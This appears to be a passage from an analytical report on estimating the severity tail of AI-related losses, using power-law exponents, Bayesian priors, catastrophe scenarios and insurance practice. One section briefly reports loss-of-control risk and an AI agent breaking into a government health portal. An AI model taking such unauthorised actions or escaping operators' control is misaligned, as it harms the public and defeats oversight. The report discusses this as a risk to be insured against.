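Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, had more data and could check how often companies of different sizes were breached. They measured size by stock market value and found that the chance of a breach grew as size^0.6. The largest breaches grew as size^0.66 up to a value of about $10 billion and then levelled off. With ζ = 1 for market values, these figures imply an exponent of 0.61, which gives an infinite mean. Leaving out the effect of size on frequency would raise the exponent to 1.52, which gives a finite mean. Whether the estimated mean is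 finite can therefore depend on which effects the analyst includes.

The exponent also changed over time. Maillart and Sornette had described the distribution as remarkably stable, but Wheatley and colleagues found that ζ fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The value of 0.61 is close to the 2007 figure, but inheritance alone can explain the fall only if the distribution of company sizes, or its connection with breaches, changed as well. The chance that a breach in the tail is more than 1,000 times the lower bound is 1 in 126 with an exponent of 0.7, but about 1 in 28 in the later model for 2015, even though that model includes a maximum size. Even for data breaches, the kind of loss it came from, the 2008 exponent would have left an insurer badly out of date within seven years.

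The maximum breach size is uncertain too. Wheatley and colleagues estimated it at about 200 million records, but they noted that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people and accepted that a far larger breach was possible.

### Harms that do not grow with the number of users

For some of the worst AI risks, severity hardly depends on the number of users. One person who used an AI system to make a biological weapon could harm millions of people who had never used it. More users might mean more people with bad intentions, and so more attacks, but the number of deaths in each would depend on the pathogen and the response to it.

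Loss of control, in which operators cannot stop an AI system from pursuing goals they did not intend, need not involve customers either. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal. Trout and colleagues also describe Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first restricted access to it so that defenders could repair their software. A model with few users could therefore threaten almost everyone with a computer. Severity in such cases depends on what the system can do and what it can reach, so Breiman's lemma gives no reason to expect severity to have the same exponent as firm sizes.

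Trout and colleagues treat AI catastrophes above and below $50 billion separately. They expect ordinary insurance markets to provide some cover for the smaller ones, but almost none for the larger ones, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control.

### Lookalike distributions

The lookalike distributions that Perrier proposed in February 2025 borrow from the process that AI replaces. They mix the known distribution of that process, F_old, with a small probability ε of an extreme failure Z:

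F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F_old(t) + ε · F_Z(t)

When Z follows a generalised Pareto distribution, experts set its shape ξ as well as ε, and the analyst recalibrates both later. Perrier also suggests a version without the added tail, in which the analyst starts with the old distribution, refits it to new data and tests whether its form still holds.

This is a sensible way to describe ordinary performance, for which the old process provides plenty of data. But the estimate of the far tail depends almost entirely on ε and ξ, which the experts guess. Suppose two experts agree that ε is 2%, but one sets ξ at 0.5 (ζ = 2) and the other at 1 (ζ = 1). The first would expect a failure 1,000 times as large as the scale of the generalised Pareto distribution in about 1 in 13 million uses, and the second in about 1 in 50,000. Doubling ε would only double either probability.

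Recalibration corrects the guess for ε faster than the guess for ξ. If ε is 2%, 1,000 uses produce about 20 extreme failures, which is enough for a fair estimate of ε but only a rough one of ξ. If ε is one in a million, it takes about 20 million uses to collect 20 extreme failures.

Perrier demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. In one version, using AI at every stage lowers the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In a second version, which links the stages differently, AI worsens both the average outcome and the worst outcomes.

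Neither result is evidence about real AI failures, because Perrier assumed the AI distributions. Some of these assumptions are odd. The "extreme" forecasting errors average about 3.7, while the ordinary ones have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" errors are usually smaller. In an appendix, Perrier suggests having a language model invent failure data when real data are scarce and then refitting the distributions to them, which would replace the experts' guesses with the model's.

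### Treating the borrowed exponent as a starting point

A borrowed exponent doesn't have to replace the data. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst expresses an initial belief about ζ as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the observed losses. The gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b, is convenient here. Its mean is a/b. If there are n tail losses and their values of ln(x_i / x_min) add up to T, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with mean

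(a + n) / (b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* losses whose logarithms add up to *b*. For the ten invented losses, T is 15.68, and the data alone give a ζ of 0.64. An analyst who believes AI losses resemble firm sizes might choose a shape of 11 and a rate of 10, which give a prior mean of 1.1. The updated estimate is then 21/25.68, or 0.82. Another analyst who prefers an analogy with a thinner tail might choose a shape of 15 and the same rate, which give a prior mean of 1.5 and an updated estimate of 0.97.

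| Prior | Prior mean of ζ | Updated estimate of ζ | Chance that a tail loss exceeds $1 billion | Probability that the mean loss is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no prior information | none | 0.64 | 1 in 38 | 95% |
| Shape 11, rate 10 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 1 in 150 | 85% |
| Shape 15, rate 10 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1 in 390 | 58% |
| Firm revenue, with its standard error | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1 in 1,100 | 35% |

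The chances in the fourth column are averages over all plausible values of ζ. Low values contribute most, so the first row gives 1 in 38 rather than the 1 in 82 calculated earlier from ζ = 0.64 alone.

A borrowed exponent has the most influence when there are few losses to check it against. The second and third rows use the same ten losses, but give chances of a billion-dollar loss that differ by a factor of 2.6. With 100 losses in the same proportions, the two estimates of ζ would be 0.67 and 0.69, and the choice of analogy would hardly matter.

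In the last row, the prior's standard deviation is just the standard error of a borrowed exponent, which is an easy mistake to make. Axtell's draft put ζ for firm sizes by revenue at 1.039, with a standard error of 0.055. A prior with that mean and standard deviation carries as much weight as about 357 losses, so the ten real losses barely change the estimate. But the standard error measures only how precisely Axtell's regression estimated the exponent of firm sizes. The prior also has to allow for how far the exponent of AI losses may be from that of firm sizes.

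Banks have a better basis for borrowing an exponent. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) describes a model for losses from events such as fraud and failed systems. The model estimates a gamma prior for a bank's tail exponent from external market data, then combines that prior with the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. Other banks run similar businesses, so the spread of their exponents is a reasonable guide to the width of the prior. Nobody has a comparable set of closely related technologies for AI.

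A prior can also rule out very heavy tails before any data are considered. In *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009), an expert expects a tail exponent of 5, and the prior excludes all values below 2. The paper calls it reasonable to assume a finite expected loss, which requires an exponent above 1. For the ten invented losses, even that weaker restriction would exclude values of ζ that have a probability of 85% under the first gamma prior. The prior should not rule out these values if the question is whether AI losses could be that extreme.

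### Choosing between analogies

Firm sizes have the best data of the likely analogies, but their connection with AI harm depends on the inheritance argument. Cyber losses are a closer analogy because, like AI harm, they can spread through shared software and involve an attacker who adapts. Henderson and colleagues estimated a density exponent of 1.74 (ζ = 0.74) from the number of organisations hit by each cyber event. This ζ is close to the 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette found for stolen records more than a decade earlier. But the two studies counted different things, and the exponent for stolen records had fallen well below 0.7 by 2015.

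Anyone borrowing this exponent should also check whether it is the density exponent or the tail exponent. An equation in the cyber paper raises 10 to the power −1.74 but gives the result for −0.74, so a careless reader could mistake the density exponent for the tail exponent.

The cyber estimate is uncertain even for cyber events. The lognormal fitted slightly better than the power law, though not significantly. Events 100 times the size of the largest were estimated to occur 206 years apart, with a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled data sets. Henderson and colleagues also treated losses as proportional to the number of victims, although they cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. If losses grew as the number of victims to the power 0.8, for example, ζ for monetary losses would be 0.93, and their $200 billion event would cost about $80 billion.

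Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents are not "just more cyber". An attacker can hijack an agent with instructions in ordinary language. Employees also fall for deceptive emails, but nobody updates all employees at once, as a developer can do with a model. This difference matters most for the far tail, because simultaneous failures turn many small losses into one enormous loss.

Cloud outages share that feature, because all of a provider's customers can lose service together when it fails. This is a good reason for *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* to recommend them. But an outage mostly stops work, while a faulty agent can continue to act, for example by sending payments or deleting files. Losses from shared failures are also hard to measure. For the faulty CrowdStrike security update that disabled computers around the world in 2024, Henderson and colleagues use a total of $1.7 billion,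 while Trout and colleagues report estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the United States alone. Measurement errors would distort ζ if they varied with event size.

The exponent for terrorism, a ζ of about 1.4, reflects what attackers achieved with the skills and weapons they had. Applying it by analogy to deliberate misuse of AI assumes that AI will not give attackers better skills or weapons, but the concern about AI is that it could.

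For ordinary claims, an analyst can estimate severity from non-AI incidents in the same category, as Trout and colleagues suggest, instead of using a single analogy for all of AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and the same is broadly true of data breaches, defamation and bad financial advice. This is the most convincing case for borrowing, because the law and the type of victim are the same. The method works for one company's claim but does not cover a flaw that produces thousands of such claims at once.

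Available data on AI losses can help an analyst choose between analogies. If the ten invented losses follow a power law, they are about 4 times as probable under the cyber exponent of 0.74 as under a firm-size exponent of 1.06, and about 53 times as probable as under the terrorism exponent of 1.4. An analyst who initially considered the three equally plausible would now give them probabilities of about 79%, 19% and 1.5%. Ten losses are enough to cast doubt on a poor analogy, but not to distinguish between two similar ones. The largest of the ten is $50 million, so they don't test the analogies beyond that amount, and losses above $1 billion may come from a different kind of failure.

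## What is done when no tail can be fitted

Insurers, regulators and AI companies have to make decisions about severe losses even when they can't fit a tail. They can describe specific disasters and ask experts how likely and costly each would be. Insurers can also limit what they promise to pay, so that their losses depend less on the far tail.

### From stories to a number

*Dark Speculation* sets out a detailed version of the first option. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the second, where experts can at least discuss them. The procedure has six steps:

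1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people then ride.
2. Insurance underwriters, who did not write the story, estimate its probability over a given period and the loss it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
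4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and real events.
5. It publishes the story and the new figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The fourth step uses the compound Poisson model, in which the expected annual loss from one kind of catastrophe is its yearly rate times its average loss. For real events, the rate is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the average loss comes from the record. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers. Suppose they gave these answers for three invented scenarios:

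| Loss | Yearly rate | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million |

The total is $300 million a year. If the underwriters had put the last scenario at 1 in 100, the total would be $1.2 billion, so one guess about the rarest event can determine most of the total. Their answers would also imply a tail exponent, even if they never mentioned one. Of the events that cost at least $1 billion, about 1 in 10 costs at least $10 billion and 1 in 111 costs $100 billion, which is close to a power law with ζ = 1.

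*Dark Speculation* proves that an analyst who ignores imagined events underestimates the expected loss. However, the proof measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates and assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The paper concedes that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". If underwriters consistently overestimate frightening events, adding scenarios will make the total estimate less accurate. The paper proposes separating the scenario writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can give a vivid scenario a very low probability, but this helps only if they are good at judging which scenarios deserve one.

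The model is also poorly suited to the heaviest tails, because it assumes that the mean loss is finite and its formulas for the uncertainty of the estimate use the variance, which is infinite for a power law with ζ of 2 or less. It treats catastrophes as independent, although according to the paper, real ones are likely to come in clusters, for example after attackers discover a new exploit.

### The terrorism exercise

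American insurers already do part of this work for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government extend the exercise to AI. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, is also the lead author of *Dark Speculation*.

Each year, the Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Losses in one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole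 terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

The exercise mainly collects estimates of losses, not of the attack's probability. The $240 billion is therefore the size of one possible event, and it can't be used to describe the severity tail without a probability. Adding one is awkward because the scenarios are so detailed. An earlier one placed a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers nearby, but the chance of exactly that attack is practically zero. A useful probability would have to cover a whole class of attacks, such as radioactive bombs in large cities, and losses vary a lot within the class.

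Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could set off further catastrophes, so an AI exercise might have to be far larger. But they argue that insurers already estimate many of the final harms, such as those of a cyberattack, in other settings, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Both are fair reasons to try. A more practical obstacle is that many insurers do not know which of their customers depend on which AI model, whereas they do know the addresses of the buildings they cover. Trout and colleagues want insurers to start tracking this dependence, and suggest that the Treasury include an AI catastrophe in its terrorism exercise.

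The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) argues that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk. Congress created the programme because insurers had stopped covering terrorism. Insurers do sell cyber cover, but they struggle with the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. This objection is stronger against copying the programme's government guarantee than its scenarios, which could help insurers measure those combined losses.

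### Probable maximum loss

Insurers often summarise a catastrophe risk with a single figure called the probable maximum loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) defines it as the largest loss an insurer could reasonably expect from one catastrophic event over a given period. A common version is the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year. Another is the loss exceeded once in 250 years on average.

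Despite its name, it is not a maximum. It is one point on the tail, and calculating it from a power law requires an exponent. If m incidents a year exceed x_min, the loss exceeded once in T years is

x_min · (mT)^(1/ζ)

The table uses the example from the first section, in which 50 incidents a year do at least $1 million of harm.

| Tail exponent ζ | Exceeded once in 100 years | Exceeded once in 250 years | Average loss when an event exceeds the 250-year figure |
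|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | infinite |
| 1.5 | $290 million | $540 million | $1.6 billion |
| 2 | $71 million | $112 million | $224 million |

The 250-year figure varies by a factor of about 110 between the first and last rows. That is still a large uncertainty, but the estimated frequency of a billion-dollar incident varied by a factor of 1,000 across the same exponents. The last column shows how large losses beyond the 250-year figure would be on average. At ζ = 1.5, an insurer with exactly enough money for the 250-year loss would face an average bill three times as large if a loss exceeded that amount.

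Analysts can also base a probable maximum loss on scenarios. Trout collected estimates of catastrophic cyber losses made by both methods:

| Year | Type of loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured losses, worldwide | £20 billion |
| 2015 | US economic losses over five years, from scenarios | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses of the world's financial sector, once in 100 years | $270–350 billion |
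| 2019 | US insured losses, from scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | UK insured losses, from scenarios | £29 billion |
| 2023 | US economic losses over five years, from scenarios | $1,100 billion |
| 2023 | US insured losses, once in 250 years | $30 billion |

The American figures alone differ by a factor of 46. Trout points out that they measure different things, and thinks that comparable estimates may agree to within a factor of ten. The two figures for US insured losses are close, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because there has been no loss of that size to check them against. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, a tenth of the 250-year estimate.

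### The insurers' record

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks and is the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also reviewed how well insurers had priced four kinds of catastrophe. The main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%.

Cyber insurers did well by this measure. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, their loss ratio was only 32.4%. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the pandemic and the move to remote work. Life insurers, who had modelled pandemics explicitly, came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers did not, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of their policies covered pandemic losses the insurers thought were excluded.

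Terrorism insurance was the clearest failure. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before the attacks.

The nuclear case is the most impressive because later data could test the prediction. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's main study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The two predictions are easy to tell apart with enough exposure, since over 4,000 reactor-years one implies about ten incidents and the other 0.2. The insurers' success was in estimating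 frequency, though, and it does not show that they knew how much harm a meltdown would do, of which they had capped their share.

Caps also weaken the evidence from loss ratios. Cyber and nuclear policies limit or exclude the worst losses, so good loss ratios show only that insurers priced the losses they covered well. Even without caps, an insurer that ignored a once-in-a-century catastrophe would have a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. Insurers included terrorism cover for free, for example, and this seemed harmless until the September 11 attacks in 2001.

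Trout concludes that insurers competently price the dangers they have recognised, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not considered. This conclusion supports writing scenarios, but it is less useful as a forecast for AI, because Trout sorted the dangers into these two groups with hindsight. In 2019, for example, cyber insurers had heard of pandemics but did not know that one would raise their claims.

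### What insurers do about AI now

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, according to Trout and colleagues. These are ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers carry the risk without charging for it.

Many insurers are now trying to exclude AI risk from their policies. S&P Global notes that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more and more insurers filing to use three standard exclusions. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI, though Munich Re and the specialist Armilla now sell cover for generative AI, according to Big “I” Virtual University's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability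 Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Exclusions appeal to insurers largely because they leave the risk with the customer and require no estimate of the tail. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

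AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not get as much insurance as it might need for potential lawsuits, and says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its insurance may not be sufficient for the harm an AI incident could cause, and that insurers may lack the capacity to cover it.

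Trout and colleagues expect heavy-tailed losses partly because AI agents are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming reliable. Their stronger reason is that policyholders depend on three model providers, so one defect could hit thousands of them together. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, but the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the tail stays the same. At ζ = 1.5, eight times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss four times as large.

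### Why pooling fails

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects $10 million in claims, and $20 million would cover them in all but about one year in 600. With 10,000 customers, it expects $100 million in claims and needs about $130 million for similar protection, which is about a third less per customer.

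Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that harms every one of them. Expected claims are the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. With 10,000 customers, the bad year costs $10 billion, so growth doesn't reduce the money needed per customer. A limit of $1 million per policy would not help either, since every customer can claim up to the limit at once.

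Pooling can also fail when losses are independent, if the tail is heavy enough. The largest of n tail losses typically grows as n^(1/ζ), while total premiums grow as n. Selling 1,000 times as many policies therefore makes the largest loss ten times smaller relative to premiums when ζ = 1.5, but ten times larger when ζ = 0.75. In the second case, one claim can exceed all the premiums collected from the other customers.

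Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude failures at the model provider for now, and cover customers' other AI losses explicitly. To price that cover, insurers would test each system's performance and monitor its use, then add a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once. Catastrophes too large for private insurers would need other arrangements.

One option is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which Dattani (2026) proposes for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. A handful of developers with similar technology would spread risk poorly. The better argument for a mutual is that its members would have their own money at stake, so they would enforce safety standards and review each other's incidents. Another option is the catastrophe bond, whose investors receive interest but lose their money if a specified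 disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests setting each developer's interest rate at a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. Investors could use an index of safety practices to rank the developers, but they would still need a probability of catastrophe to set the base rate.

### Fits against scenarios

People who prefer fitted tails object that scenario estimates rest on unstated assumptions. An underwriter who answers "1 in 1,000" may be unable to explain why not 1 in 100. Another objection is that such estimates can't be checked against outcomes, which is true of a single rare scenario but less so of a large collection. If experts gave each of 100 independent scenarios a 1% chance per year, about one should happen every year, and five years without any would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high. If they gave each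 a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the expected wait for the first would be about a century. A fitted tail has a similar limitation, because new incidents soon test its predictions for moderately large losses but not for the far tail.

Defenders of scenarios reply that readers cannot tell from an exponent of 1.5 what the fit assumes. An analyst who extrapolates from chatbot lawsuits to a $100 billion loss, for example, has assumed that both belong to the same tail. A scenario at least has to describe how the loss would happen, so engineers can dispute the steps and look for ways to interrupt them. It can also involve systems that do not exist yet.

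*Dark Speculation* adds that people who rely on history tend to believe nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. This criticism applies to the analyst in the paper's model, who averages past losses, but not to someone who fits a power law, which always gives some probability to losses larger than any yet seen. The paper therefore does not show that scenarios do better than a fitted tail.

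Each method can expose mistakes in the other. Converting scenario estimates into an exponent, as in the invented example above, shows whether the experts have assumed a tail far heavier or thinner than any on record. If a fit predicts a $10 billion loss every 20 years and nobody can describe how one would happen, either the fit is wrong or the experts have missed a scenario. Agreement between the fit and the scenario estimates would be reassuring only if the experts made their estimates without having seen the fit.

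### Which decisions need a tail probability

Many decisions about severe AI incidents require much less than a severity tail.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| How much an insurer promises to pay | The largest sum it can afford |
| Reserves for capped policies | The total of the limits that one failure could trigger |
| Which incidents companies must report | A level of harm, and roughly how many incidents exceed it |
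| Which safeguards to build first | A ranking of scenarios |
| The price of cover for losses above $10 billion | The probability of such losses |
| Whether a costly safeguard is worthwhile | The expected harm it prevents |

The first two rows of the table require only a bound. An insurer with 1,000 policies of up to $1 million each cannot owe more than $1 billion, whatever the tail looks like. Holding that much money is expensive, so insurers prefer to reserve for a 250-year loss, which again requires a probability. A legal cap on liability also sets a bound, but only on what the company pays. For nuclear power, Congress combined compulsory insurance with a government guarantee for losses beyond it. Lawmakers could do the same for AI without a fitted tail, but taxpayers would carry a risk of unknown size.

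A reporting threshold depends on incidents that happen often enough to be counted in a database. If it produces too many reports, the regulator can raise it. A ranking of scenarios can also hold despite large errors in the estimates. If two scenarios have the same estimated probability and cost the same to prevent, but one would do 1,000 times as much damage, that one deserves priority even if the estimate of their relative probability is wrong by a factor of 100.

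The price of cover for very large losses is highly sensitive to errors in the exponent, ζ. For example, investors in a $100 million catastrophe bond might lose everything if an incident costs more than $10 billion. If 50 incidents a year again exceed $1 million, the investors' expected loss is $500,000 a year when ζ is 1, $5,000 when it is 1.5 and $50 when it is 2. A scenario can settle the price only if its probability is more reliable than the estimate of the exponent.

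Deciding whether to buy an expensive safeguard sometimes requires knowing only whether the probability of a loss is above or below a break-even point. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and would prevent a $100 billion loss pays for itself if the chance of that loss is more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Experts whose estimates range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 500 disagree by a factor of 50, but every estimate in that range justifies the purchase. If their estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the buyer needs a better estimate of the tail or must judge how much to pay for protection against a risk nobody can measure.
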